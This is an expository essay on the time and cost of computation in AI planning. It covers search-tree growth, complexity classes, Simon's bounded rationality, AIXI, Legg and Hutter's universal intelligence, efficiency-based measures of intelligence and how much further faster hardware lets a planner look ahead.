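# Computation time and cost in planning, and whether faster hardware can remove them

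## What planning costs and how the cost is measured

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means choosing actions by computing their likely consequences before taking them. For example, a chess program compares lines of play, and a delivery robot compares routes. The agent (the person, program or robot that chooses) needs a model of the world to predict what each action would lead to, and a way to score the outcomes. Running the model takes time and energy, and the machine costs money.

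Theorists disagree about how much computation cost matters. Some define the best possible agent as though computation took no time or resources, and leave the cost to whoever builds the agent. Others include computation cost in their definition of "intelligent" or "rational". Part of the disagreement is factual, about whether faster hardware can remove the cost or at least make it negligible. The rest is philosophical. If computation cost is an engineering matter, a theory of reasoning under limited computation might be no more than advice about today's machines, and it is not obvious that such advice counts as a theory.

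### A robot choosing a route

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023) uses the example of a robot that carries coffee and parcels around an office. In the simplest version, the robot knows the map perfectly and has to get from location A to location G. Each action takes it to a neighbouring location, and a plan is a sequence of these actions.

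If every location offers four moves and the robot looks five moves ahead, it has 4 possible first moves, 16 two-move routes and 4^5 = 1,024 five-move routes. These routes form a tree, with the starting location A at the root and four new branches at every point. In general, a tree with b options at each step (the branching factor) and d steps (the horizon) has b^d complete routes, so each extra step multiplies the work by b. With four options per step, looking ten moves ahead gives 4^10 = 1,048,576 routes, and looking twenty moves ahead gives about 1.1 trillion.

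Counting the intermediate points as well makes little difference, because three quarters of the ten-move tree's 1,398,101 points lie in the last layer. Breadth-first search examines all the one-move routes, then all the two-move routes, and so on. Because the last layer holds most of the points, lecture slides from UMBC (the University of Maryland, Baltimore County) give the time it takes simply as "of order b^d". The memory it needs grows in the same way.

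For this robot, though, the tree greatly overstates the difficulty. Going north and then east often ends in the same place as going east and then north. If the building has 50 locations, a program that keeps a record of where it has been needs to consider only four moves from each, 200 in total. Failing to detect such repeats can turn a linear problem into an exponential one, according to slides from the University of Washington. So b^d measures the work one method requires, and a better method may solve the same problem with far less.

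### Four things "cost" can mean

The cost of planning can refer to at least four quantities. Computation cost is the number of elementary operations (additions, comparisons, memory reads) that a computation needs, whatever machine runs it. Latency is the clock time between posing the question and having the answer. The third quantity is the money and energy spent on the computation. The fourth is opportunity cost, the value of what the agent or its machine could have done in the time spent computing.

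Some invented figures show how these measures differ. The robot stops at a corner and scores about a million ten-move routes. Each route takes a thousand operations to score, so the decision takes about a billion. The robot makes 200 such decisions a day. Its chip performs 100 million operations a second and draws 5 watts. The owner then replaces it with a chip that is ten times faster and draws 20 watts.

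| Cost | Old chip | New chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations per decision | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Latency of the computation | 10 seconds | 1 second |
| Energy per decision | 50 joules | 20 joules |
| Time the robot stands still each day | 33 minutes | 3.3 minutes |

Faster hardware does not change the number of operations, which depends on the program and the problem. For a given problem, only a better program reduces it. Complexity theorists count operations, or something proportional to them, so that their results hold for every machine.

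A chip that is k times faster, with k = 10 here, divides only the computing part of latency by k. *Active Visual Perception* (2025), on robots that move their cameras to see better, includes planning, communication, motion and sensing in the total delay that matters. If planning takes 10 seconds and everything else takes four, the new chip cuts the total from 14 seconds to 5, which is less than a threefold gain. Delay can also make a plan outdated. A camera angle that would have revealed a half-hidden object is useless if the object has since moved behind something else.

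Energy is power multiplied by time, so it falls only if the power draw rises by less than a factor of k. Had the new chip drawn 100 watts, each decision would have used 100 joules, double the old figure. The chip's purchase price is an additional cost. In a machine that moves about, computing may also account for only a small part of the energy use. *Energy Efficiency in Robotics Software* (2025), a review of work from 2020 to 2024, advises designers to start with gentler acceleration and less stopping and starting, which save the most energy, and to keep computing overheads from reducing those savings. It adds that some reported energy savings add more delay than an urgent task can allow.

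Opportunity cost is the hardest of the four to assess, because planning ties up both the robot's body and its processor. The new chip cuts the body's wait from ten seconds to one, which is a clear gain. But a billion operations spent on routes still can't be spent on other work, such as processing camera images. Each second of waiting in the corridor also does as much harm as before, because the coffee cools at the same rate.

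Researchers can include this penalty for waiting in the utility that the robot maximises. *Learning When to Quit* (2021), on planning robot movements, defines utility as a function of both path quality and computation time. Poole and Mackworth plot an example in which the answer improves with computation while the penalty for waiting grows in proportion to the time. The agent does best by acting after about 2.5 units of time. If it waits longer than 4.3 units, it does worse than if it had acted immediately on its first guess.

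Extra computation can do harm even when it adds no delay or expense. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) studies a robot that plans from images by repeatedly predicting possible futures with a learned model. The robot may miss a useful action if it stops too early, but planning for too long can lead it to favour an action that looks good only because the model is wrong about it. A faster chip lets such a robot reach the point of planning too long sooner.

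### Chance and hidden states

So far we have assumed that the robot moves as commanded and that its map is right. A Markov decision process (MDP) drops the first assumption. It is a model of step-by-step choice in which the next state depends by fixed probabilities on the present state and action. A "state" includes everything about the situation that helps to predict what comes next. For example, "forward" might take the robot to the next junction nine times in ten and past it one time in ten. The model also assigns rewards, which might be plus ten for delivering coffee and minus one for each move.

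A fixed list of moves no longer works, because the robot cannot predict exactly where it will be. It needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. The tree also grows faster. With four actions and two possible results of each, every step multiplies the number of branches by eight instead of four, so ten steps give 1,073,741,824 branches instead of about a million.

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent also cannot see the state directly. Two corridors may look alike, or the person who ordered the coffee may have moved. The robot has only probabilities, such as 0.7 that it is in the east corridor and 0.3 that it is in the west one, and it updates them after each observation. It has to plan over these sets of probabilities and over what it might see next, and some actions, such as going up to a door to read the sign, are worth taking only for the information. If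 only location matters, a building with 50 locations has 50 states, but there are infinitely many ways to assign probabilities to those states. Poole and Mackworth say that designers often assume full observability just to keep the reasoning tractable.

### Listing the states or describing them

A robot that only moves among 50 locations has 50 possible states, few enough to list. If the robot also has ten parcels to deliver, the state must include where the robot is and where each parcel is, either at one of the 50 locations or on board. That makes 50 × 51^10 combinations, about 6 × 10^18, which is too many to list. But a description of the same problem fits on a page, with one variable for the robot, one for each parcel, and a few rules for moving, picking up and putting down.

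The simplest compact descriptions use yes/no variables, such as "the door to the lab is open". With n variables, there are 2^n states. Thirty variables give more than a billion states, and each additional variable doubles the number.

Whether planning counts as easy or hard depends on how the problem is written down, because the usual measures compare the work with the length of the input. A program that examines every state once counts as fast if the input is a list of states, since the work grows in proportion to the input. If the input instead describes the same problem using n binary variables, the program still takes 2^n steps, but the input may not be much longer than n, so the program counts as impractically slow. Reports that planning in MDPs is "efficient" usually assume that the input lists every state.

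Plans can also be very long. Helmert and Röger (2025), in the Basel lecture course *Planning and Optimization*, observe that a plan never needs to visit a state twice, so any solvable problem with n binary variables has a plan of at most 2^n − 1 actions. Some problems need that many. A thirty-digit binary counter that goes up by one at a time takes over a billion actions to get from all zeros to all ones, even though a few lines are enough to describe it.

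### P, NP, PSPACE and EXP

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the time or memory they need grows with the length n of the input. The classes below contain yes/no problems, so "find the lowest-cost plan" has to be rephrased as "is there a plan with cost at most K?"

- P contains the problems that some program solves in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.
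- NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time, however long it takes to find the proof.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time.
- EXP contains the problems that a program can solve in at most 2^p(n) steps, where p(n) is a polynomial.

Each class includes the one before it. The least obvious step is perhaps that EXP includes PSPACE. This holds because a program with polynomial memory has only exponentially many configurations, and it will loop forever if it repeats one.

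A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. Complete problems are the hardest in their class, in the sense that a fast program for one would give a fast program for every problem in the class. For example, planning with yes/no variables is PSPACE-complete.

Mathematicians have proved less about these classes than talk of "intractable" problems suggests. They know that P differs from EXP because Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that programs with enough extra time can solve strictly more problems. At least one of the three steps from P up to EXP must therefore be a real increase, but nobody has an accepted proof of which. Most researchers believe that all three are, including the step from P to NP.

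An EXP-complete problem provably has no polynomial-time program, but the same claim about a PSPACE-complete problem rests on the well-supported but unproven belief that P ≠ PSPACE. Helmert and Röger therefore state that classical planning has no polynomial algorithm unless P = PSPACE. These results concern the worst inputs of each length, so a particular morning's deliveries may still be easy to plan.

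### Simon's bounded rationality

The philosophical dispute goes back to Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence. He criticized the idea of perfect rationality, which means taking, at every moment, the action with the highest expected utility given the available information. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) found no evidence that people perform the computations this requires in any complex choice. He proposed an approach now called bounded rationality, which counts limits on computing capacity among the constraints that define rational choice, like limits on how fast an organism can move.

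In Simon's chess example, sixteen moves in the middle game, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal variations, or roughly 32 options per move. Simon instead looked for a move that led to a clearly won position, checked the opponent's replies, and tried another move if one of them spoiled the win. In the two positions he tested, this left fewer than 100 variations to examine. Two positions and a rough estimate are thin evidence, and the method doesn't guarantee finding the best move. But it cut the number of variations by a factor of about 10^22, which is far more than any new chip has improved on its predecessor.

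Simon called a general decision rule satisficing: the decision-maker sets an aspiration level, examines alternatives one at a time, and takes the first that meets it. The level rises when good alternatives are easy to find and falls when they are not. Someone selling a house this way starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it as offers come in. To compute the optimal acceptance price, the seller would need almost complete information about the probabilities of all future offers.

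An economist can reply that satisficing is just optimisation with the cost of search included. Simon (1978), in his Nobel lecture *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, granted that search can take this form and said he had shown this himself in 1956. He objected that the chooser would then have to estimate the marginal costs and returns of further search, in a situation already too complicated to compute. His objection seems right to me, but it leaves open whether a designer with more computing power could do the estimating beforehand.

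Simon also distinguished the problem of how an agent should behave given its limits from the problem of how to raise those limits. Anyone who calls computation cost an engineering matter is assuming that raising the limits far enough will make the first problem disappear. Simon's own work partly supports this assumption. He and three colleagues had studied how a factory should smooth its production when demand fluctuates. Solving this problem exactly often took far too much computation, so they assumed that all the factory's costs were quadratic, which makes the best rule linear and easy to calculate. The rule is optimal under that assumption but only satisfactory in practice. A faster computer could make the simplification unnecessary, and Simon expected the recommendations of decision theory to change as computers grew more powerful.

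A theory of bounded rationality can give different advice for different machines without itself changing, because it can take the machine as an input, along with the agent's goals and information. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) took this approach. They rejected perfect rationality as a foundation for artificial intelligence because no real system can satisfy it, and replaced it with bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal if it does at least as well as any other program the same machine could run in the same environment. *Bounded Rationality, Heuristics, Computational Complexity, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) looks to complexity theory for a firmer foundation, since results about how the required computation grows with problem size do not depend on the speed of any particular computer. In 1955, Simon hoped that his definitions would help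 in areas far beyond "existing or prospective computing equipment", and the word "prospective" suggests that he did not expect faster machines to make them unnecessary.

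## Definitions of intelligence that leave computation out

Simon's bounded rationality and Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality both judge how well an agent reasons given its computational limits. Other theorists describe the best possible agent first and leave the computation it would need for later. They accept that computation takes time and resources, but don't think this belongs in a definition of rationality or intelligence.

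### Perfect and calculative rationality

Perfect rationality, the standard that Simon criticized, requires an agent to take the best action at every instant, so its computations must take no time. A weaker standard, calculative rationality, requires only that the agent eventually return the action that would have been best when it began deliberating.

Suppose an office robot finds a lift open and spends ten seconds comparing it with the stairs, but the lift leaves after six seconds. A perfectly rational robot would have stepped in at once, while a calculatively rational one reaches the same decision four seconds after the lift has left. A chip twice as fast would solve this particular problem, because the robot would decide after five seconds.

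The two standards pick the same action when nothing relevant changes during deliberation, as in chess without a clock. A program that worked through Simon's 10^24 chess variations at a billion a second would need about 32 million years for one move, but the delay would not make it any less calculatively rational. Bounded optimality takes the delay into account because a machine can do only so much computation "before the world changes", as Russell explains in *Defining Intelligence*.

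### McCarthy's two kinds of adequacy

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes proposed dividing the problem of artificial intelligence into two parts, which McCarthy explained in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977). The epistemological part covers which facts about the world an observer can get, how a computer can represent them, and which conclusions follow from them. The heuristic part covers how to search through possibilities and match patterns.

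He gave a test for telling the two apart. In it, a robot stores everything it observes as sentences and adds new sentences only when they follow logically from the ones it has. Whenever the sentence "I should emit output X now" appears, the robot emits X. If no program could reach the goal by such deductions, however fast it ran, the robot's theory of the world is epistemologically inadequate. If some program could reach the goal but none could do so at a reasonable speed, the theory is only heuristically inadequate.

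One of McCarthy's examples concerns toy blocks. Programs of the 1970s could represent that block A was on block B, but not where on B it sat or how much room it left. A robot with such a program could not work out that sliding A to one side would make room for another block, even with a faster processor. McCarthy believed that most formalisms of the time failed in this way.

McCarthy's stated reasons support separating the problem of whether a program could succeed in principle from the problem of making it fast. They give less support to solving the first before the second, though that order seems to follow. He pointed out that the same questions about information arise in many tasks, that one solution can serve many search methods, and that a very hard problem is easier to attack in parts. He also wrote that AI, unlike philosophy, must consider what an agent can know with the computing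 facilities it actually has.

How much the separation helps depends on the task. For chess, nearly all the difficulty is in the search. The epistemological part takes a page, because the rules contain every fact a player needs.

### AIXI

Marcus Hutter took the idea of capability in principle as far as it would go. AIXI, his mathematical model of an optimal learning agent with unlimited computation, starts with no specific knowledge of its environment. In each cycle it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. It chooses its action in cycle k by this rule:

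aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−l(q))

- a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, with the number of the cycle attached. The last cycle that the agent plans for is m.
- U is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and q is a program for it. Each q is a hypothesis about how the environment works.
- The condition under the last sum picks out the programs that would output exactly these observations and rewards in response to these actions.
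- l(q) is the length of q in bits. The weight 2^(−l(q)) halves with each additional bit, so simpler hypotheses count for more.
- Each "max" is a choice by the agent, and each Σ over o and r adds up the possible responses. "Argmax" means the action that gives the largest total.

For example, suppose that one cycle remains and only two programs fit the history so far, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which normalize to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Going left earns 0.3 if the shorter program is correct, going right earns 0.9 if the longer one is correct, and either earns nothing otherwise. The expected rewards are 0.24 for left and 0.18 for right, so the agent goes left.

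In the full rule, the choices and responses form a tree like the ones in the last section. With four actions and ten possible responses, a ten-cycle plan has 40^10, or about 10^16, branches, and each branch involves a sum over infinitely many programs. The formula has no term for the number of operations this takes. AIXI chooses the same action whether the calculation takes a microsecond or a billion years, because the environment responds only after AIXI acts.

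### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the same ideas into a score for any agent. Their informal definition is that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is:

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, described only by the probability with which it takes each action after each possible history. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with K(μ) = 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with K(μ) = 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) is the weighted total of the expected rewards across all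 environments in E.

Planning can raise an agent's score. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest or climb. Resting in cycle k earns 2^(−k−4). Climbing in cycle k earns nothing, but the agent then slides down in cycle k+1 and earns 2^(−k−1). Over the two cycles, climbing and sliding earn more than five times as much as resting twice. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, while one that looks two steps ahead climbs and gets a higher score. Looking ahead requires comparing more possibilities, but the formula deducts nothing for the extra work.

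AIXI has the highest Υ of any agent. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, would score very low because it could only play chess.

Slowness can still lower an agent's score indirectly. Suppose each cycle lasts one second and failing to respond counts as an action. A slow agent would then miss opportunities and collect less reward, so V would be lower. Latency, the number of operations, energy and money affect V only if they change what the agent does.

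### "Superfluous, or wrong"

When they surveyed other definitions of machine intelligence, Legg and Hutter found several that mentioned limited resources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, defined intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. They called any such addition "either superfluous, or wrong". Their argument has four steps:

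1. Limited computational resources are either an unavoidable part of reality or they are not.
2. If they are unavoidable, every agent already has them, and mentioning them adds nothing to the definition.
3. If they are avoidable, there could be an agent without them. A definition that requires limited resources would deny that this agent is intelligent, however much it could do, and so would be wrong.
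4. Mentioning limited resources is therefore superfluous or wrong.

They supported the third step with two cases. In one, someone discovers a model of computation far more powerful than the current one, and it would be odd to say that the resulting machines were not intelligent. In the other, a rat can learn and solve problems as well as a human, and nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is much smaller.

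The new model of computation is a problem for definitions that make limited resources a condition of intelligence, while the rat is a problem for definitions that divide ability by resources used. The argument in step 2 does not apply to the second kind, because agents that all have limits may still differ in how well they use their resources. Similarly, every car burns some fuel or power, but it is still informative to say how far a car goes on a given amount.

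The rat example seems right about brain size, but people treat time differently. If two students hand in the same perfect exam, one after an hour and the other after a week, most people would call the faster one brighter. Legg and Hutter could reply that speed is part of performance in any environment with a clock, and their measure allows for this. But that doesn't explain why someone choosing between two programs should ignore the other computing resources they use.

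They made a similar objection to a definition by the mathematician Warren D. Smith, which required all the problems an agent faces to be in P. They argued that if a breakthrough let agents solve some hard NP problems too, those agents would surely be more intelligent. This criticism is fair, but it concerns which problems an agent can solve. It leaves open whether two agents that solve the same problems with different amounts of computation should get the same score.

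Legg and Hutter conceded that efficiency matters in practice. They wrote that a key goal of artificial intelligence is to find the algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computational resources. They also noted that their intelligence measure, Υ, already gives higher scores to agents that learn quickly from little data.

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, K, exactly, so a practical test of intelligence needs a substitute. Legg and Hutter suggested Levin's Kt complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 20-bit program that runs for 2^20 steps therefore has a complexity of 40. They considered this reasonable because people don't usually call a short program simple if it takes an enormous time to run. However, this running time is the environment's, and the test still ignores how long the agent spends computing.

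### Wang's reply

One of the definitions they criticised came from Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". "Insufficient" is stronger than "limited". A pocket calculator has very limited resources, but they are sufficient for every task it accepts. An intelligent system, in Wang's sense, has to meet three conditions:

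- It is finite, with a roughly constant speed and memory at any given time, and it manages these resources itself. When an ordinary computer's disk fills up, the user has to decide what to delete.
- It works in real time. New tasks can arrive at any moment, each with a deadline or some pressure to finish soon.
- It is open to any task that someone can express in a form it accepts, even one that is beyond its present skills or conflicts with its beliefs.

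Wang answers the dilemma in the online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, arguing that systems with limited resources have fundamentally different properties from those with unlimited resources. A limited system need not converge on the unlimited one as its resources grow. If that is right, a designer may learn little about real machines, even very fast ones, by studying AIXI.

Whether a system converges probably depends on the third condition, openness. A robot whose memory is full has to forget some things. If it works in one building with a fixed list of tasks, enough extra memory will let it keep everything, and its rule for forgetting will no longer matter. If new tasks and observations never stop arriving, doubling the memory only delays when it fills up. The robot then needs a good rule for forgetting however much memory it has, and AIXI has no such rule because it never forgets.

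By Wang's definition, the vastly more powerful machines could still be intelligent, provided that they were finite and faced more than they could handle. Only a machine with enough resources for everything it might meet would not qualify.

Wang holds that once a computer has enough knowledge and resources to solve a problem by a fixed procedure, solving it takes only computation and no intelligence. An awkward consequence is that a faster chip could turn a task that requires intelligence into one that does not, with no change in the task itself. Wang accepts something close to this. He points out that people do not usually regard checking every possibility and picking the best as an intelligent way to solve a problem, and that this is basically what AIXI does. He describes Legg and Hutter's definition as different from his and aimed at a different problem, but does not call it wrong.

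### Two agents with identical behaviour

Suppose agents A and B respond in the same way to every possible history. A uses a billion operations per decision and B uses a million times as many, but B's processor is a million times faster, so both answer after one second.

Υ is the same for both because the formula depends only on behaviour. Legg and Hutter accept this result. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up its answers in a gigantic table, and they replied that they "simply do not care" whether an agent is efficient or absurdly inefficient. They care about how many problems it can solve.

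If both programs run on A's processor, A still answers in one second, but B takes a million seconds, or more than eleven days. B now scores far lower in any environment where response time matters. So Υ ranks a program together with its machine. That is right for someone who wants to know what an installed system can do, but it hides the main difference between the programs from someone deciding which one to develop further.

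Under Wang's definition, the operation counts alone do not settle the original case. If B has enough resources to try every possibility for every task it accepts, it is merely computing. If both agents are adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources, both are intelligent, and Wang allows that one can be more intelligent than the other if it adapts more efficiently.

### Measures that include efficiency

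Several researchers have tried to define a general score for ability that also accounts for resources. Ben Goertzel's *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) defines two measures. One averages an agent's success over environments and goals, weighted by how much each matters in practice. The other, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, divides the success by the computational resources used.

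If the measure is divided by computation, a device that does one simple thing passably with very little computation could score higher than a capable planner. For example, an agent that earns 0.5 using one unit of computation gets a ratio of 0.5, while an agent that earns a perfect 1.0 using three units gets 0.33. Goertzel also kept the undivided measure, which avoids having to call the simple device more capable.

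Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed in 2008 to measure optimisation power in bits and divide it by the resources used. If only one in a million possible outcomes is at least as good as the one the agent achieves, by the agent's own preferences, it has exerted about 20 bits of optimisation. Brute force scores poorly on this measure. Picking the best of 2^20 random tries gives roughly 20 bits, and reaching 30 bits takes 2^30 tries, about a thousand times as many. His essay *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* discusses the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion to use a production function, which gives a system's output for each combination of inputs. Any such account needs a common scale for unlike inputs such as time, memory and energy. If market prices supply the scale, cheaper chips will raise a program's score even if the program stays the same.

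In *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010), José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed a test that an examiner can stop at any moment, with a more accurate score the longer it runs. The test adjusts its difficulty to the agent and counts physical time, so that it can compare very slow systems with very fast ones. The score therefore depends on how quickly the agent responds, but not on how many operations it performs.

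François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, relative to the experience a system needs, the knowledge its designers built in, and how far the new tasks differ from those it has seen. By this standard, a system that learns a game from ten examples is more intelligent than one that needs ten thousand to reach the same level, other things being equal. He mentioned efficiency in computation, time and energy as possible additions but left them out of the formal definition. His measure therefore rewards efficient use of data, as Υ also does, but not efficient use of computation.

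The table applies these measures to agents A and B, assuming that both have the same built-in knowledge and learn from the same experience.

| Measure | B on a processor a million times faster | Both on the same processor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal intelligence | Equal | B lower if the environment has a clock |
| Goertzel's efficient measure | B gets a millionth of A's score | B gets a millionth or less |
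| Yudkowsky's ratio, counting operations | B gets a millionth of A's score | B gets a millionth or less |
| Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test | Equal | B usually lower, because it completes fewer turns |
| Chollet's measure | Equal | Equal, unless the tasks are timed |

Only the two measures that count operations distinguish the agents in both columns. On the other measures, a faster processor fully makes up for the wasteful program.

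### Why no speed-up yields AIXI

Faster hardware can make B as good as A, but it cannot turn any machine into AIXI. AIXI's rule requires the total weight of all programs that reproduce the agent's history. Some programs produce the right output after a long time, and others run forever without producing anything more. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. A faster machine can run each candidate program proportionally further, but at any finite speed it will remain unknown whether some programs finish. Legg and Hutter add that even if K were computable, accurately calculating the expected rewards would be infeasible in practice.

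For many incomputable quantities, a program can print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although nobody can tell when it has done so. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that AIXI's actions cannot be found even in this way. They also showed that the method does work for a version of AIXI that accepts any action within a small margin of the best. The first result supports a literal reading of Wang's claim about convergence, since no series of computable agents is guaranteed to settle on what AIXI would do. But the designer can make the loss in expected reward as small as they like, so the first result alone does not make AIXI irrelevant to limited machines.

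Working approximations of AIXI give up much more. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Joel Veness and colleagues, 2011) replaced the set of all programs with models that predict the next symbol from a bounded number of recent ones, and the full tree of futures with a random sample. The resulting agent learned several small games, including noughts and crosses and a simplified form of poker, without knowing the rules beforehand. This shows that AIXI's design can guide a real program, though only for problems far simpler than those its definition covers.

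Hutter's own computable version, AIXItl, limits the candidates to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle. Each candidate proposes an action and estimates the reward it will collect. In a preparatory stage, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the candidates that provably never overestimate their reward. In every cycle, it runs the remaining candidates and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate. Running about 2^l programs for t steps each takes time of order t × 2^l per cycle. The preparatory stage takes additional time that grows exponentially with the maximum length of the proofs.

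Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well, by his ordering of agents, as any program that has length at most l, runs for at most t steps per cycle, and has a short enough proof that it never overestimates its expected reward. AIXItl uses about 2^l times as much computation as those programs. The theorem does not cover other programs that use as much computation as AIXItl, so it does not prove that AIXItl is the best program for the machine it runs on.

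The computation quickly becomes infeasible as the limit on program length grows. A limit of 100 bits allows programs of about a dozen characters. Even if each ran for a single step, a machine performing 10^18 steps a second would need about 40,000 years per cycle. A machine a thousand times faster would need about 40 years. Given the original 40,000 years, it could handle programs of 110 bits instead of 100.

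## How much further a faster machine can plan

A thousandfold speed-up lets AIXItl search programs only ten bits longer, because each extra bit doubles its work. A planner that searches a tree of routes is limited in the same way, but each extra step multiplies its work by the branching factor b.

Suppose a machine has just enough time to examine every route of d steps, b^d in all. A machine k times faster can examine k × b^d routes in the same time, so its new horizon d′ satisfies

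b^d′ = k × b^d

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

d′ − d = log k / log b

The gain does not depend on d. A thousandfold speed-up lets the office robot, which has four options at each step, plan about five more steps ahead (log 1,000 / log 4 = 4.98), whether it could previously plan ten steps ahead or a hundred.

### Chess

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, close to the 32 that Simon's estimate implies. Programmers measure the horizon in half-moves, each of which is one player's turn. A machine a thousand times faster can search about 1.9 half-moves further, since log 1,000 / log 35 is 1.94. If the old machine could examine all 1,500,625 sequences of four half-moves, the new one can examine 1.5 billion sequences, not quite enough to cover all 1.84 billion sequences of six half-moves.

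Chess programs can use alpha-beta pruning to skip many of these sequences without changing the move they choose. Suppose a program has found a move that leads at worst to a draw. If it then finds that the opponent has a winning reply to another move, it can reject that move without checking the other 34 replies. If the program always tries the best move first, it examines only about 2 × b^(d/2) sequences, or 2,449 for four half-moves. The same thousandfold speed-up then adds 2 × log k / log b, or 3.9 half-moves. No program reaches this ideal, because it has to search to find out which move is best.

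Ideal pruning roughly doubles the planning horizon, while a faster chip adds a fixed number of half-moves to it.

Other problems benefit much more from speed. The usual method of multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ multiplications. Because 1,000 × n³ = (10n)³, a machine 1,000 times faster can multiply tables with ten times as many rows and columns in the same time.

| Speed-up | Cost n³: size of problem | Chess, full search | Chess, ideal pruning | Cost 2^n: number of variables |
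| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.2 times larger | 0.6 more half-moves | 1.3 more | 3 more |
| 1,000 | 10 times larger | 1.9 more | 3.9 more | 10 more |
| 1 million | 100 times larger | 3.9 more | 7.8 more | 20 more |
| 1 billion | 1,000 times larger | 5.8 more | 11.7 more | 30 more |

These figures apply only to particular methods. The robot that kept a record of its 50 locations avoided searching the tree by using a better program on the same chip. The formula log k / log b would matter much less if every planning problem had such a shortcut.

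### How a plan can imitate a computer

Complexity theorists have shown that many kinds of planning probably have no general shortcut, and that some certainly have none. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) studied one of the simplest kinds. A problem in STRIPS, a planning notation from 1971, consists of yes/no conditions, a starting state, a goal and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and postconditions, which it makes true or false. For example, an agent can move block C from block A to the table only if C is on A and nothing is on C. Afterwards, C is on the table and nothing is on A.

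Bylander's main result is that deciding whether a plan of any length exists is PSPACE-complete. This holds even when the agent knows the starting state, actions always work, and no action has more than two preconditions and two postconditions. The result applies to every planning program.

His proof turns computations into plans. A Turing machine is a very simple model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a short list of rules. One rule might be: "In state q, on reading 1, write 0, move one cell right and switch to state r." Helmert and Röger give a compact version of the translation, with one action for each rule and each cell. For the example rule and cell 5, the action is:

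- Preconditions: the machine is in state q, the head is at cell 5, and cell 5 contains 1.
- Postconditions: the machine is in state r, the head is at cell 6, and cell 5 contains 0.

A machine with 20 rules and 1,000 tape cells becomes a planning problem with 20,000 actions, which is long but manageable. The starting state describes the initial tape, and the goal is for the machine to output "yes", so a plan exists exactly when the machine would output "yes". STRIPS planning is therefore at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE.

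In these constructed problems, at most one action is possible at each point, so the branching factor is 1 and the difficulty comes entirely from the length of the plan. A tape of 1,000 cells has at least 2^1,000 possible contents, and the machine may run through a huge number of them before it finishes.

### Chance, hidden states and several agents

Bylander's problem is hard if P and PSPACE differ, which is believed but unproven. When actions have uncertain results, planning can be proven hard without that assumption. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) reports that, for compactly described MDPs in which the agent can always see the state, deciding whether some plan reaches the goal with at least a given probability is EXP-complete. Since P and EXP are known to differ, no polynomial-time program can solve all such problems. If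 plans may take only a polynomial number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and its difficulty again depends on P and PSPACE differing. If the input lists every state, polynomial-time programs exist.

Hidden states make planning hard even when the input lists every state. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in POMDPs over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues state this result for horizons shorter than the number of states. Planning is hard partly because the best action can depend on everything the agent has observed so far. With four possible observations at each step, a complete policy for twenty steps must cover about 1.5 trillion sequences of observations.

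With no limit on the horizon, a planning problem can be undecidable, meaning that no program solves it in every case, however fast the machine. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this in 1999, in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, for the problem of whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. Their result applies when the agent acts over an infinite or indefinite period and has only probabilistic information about the state.

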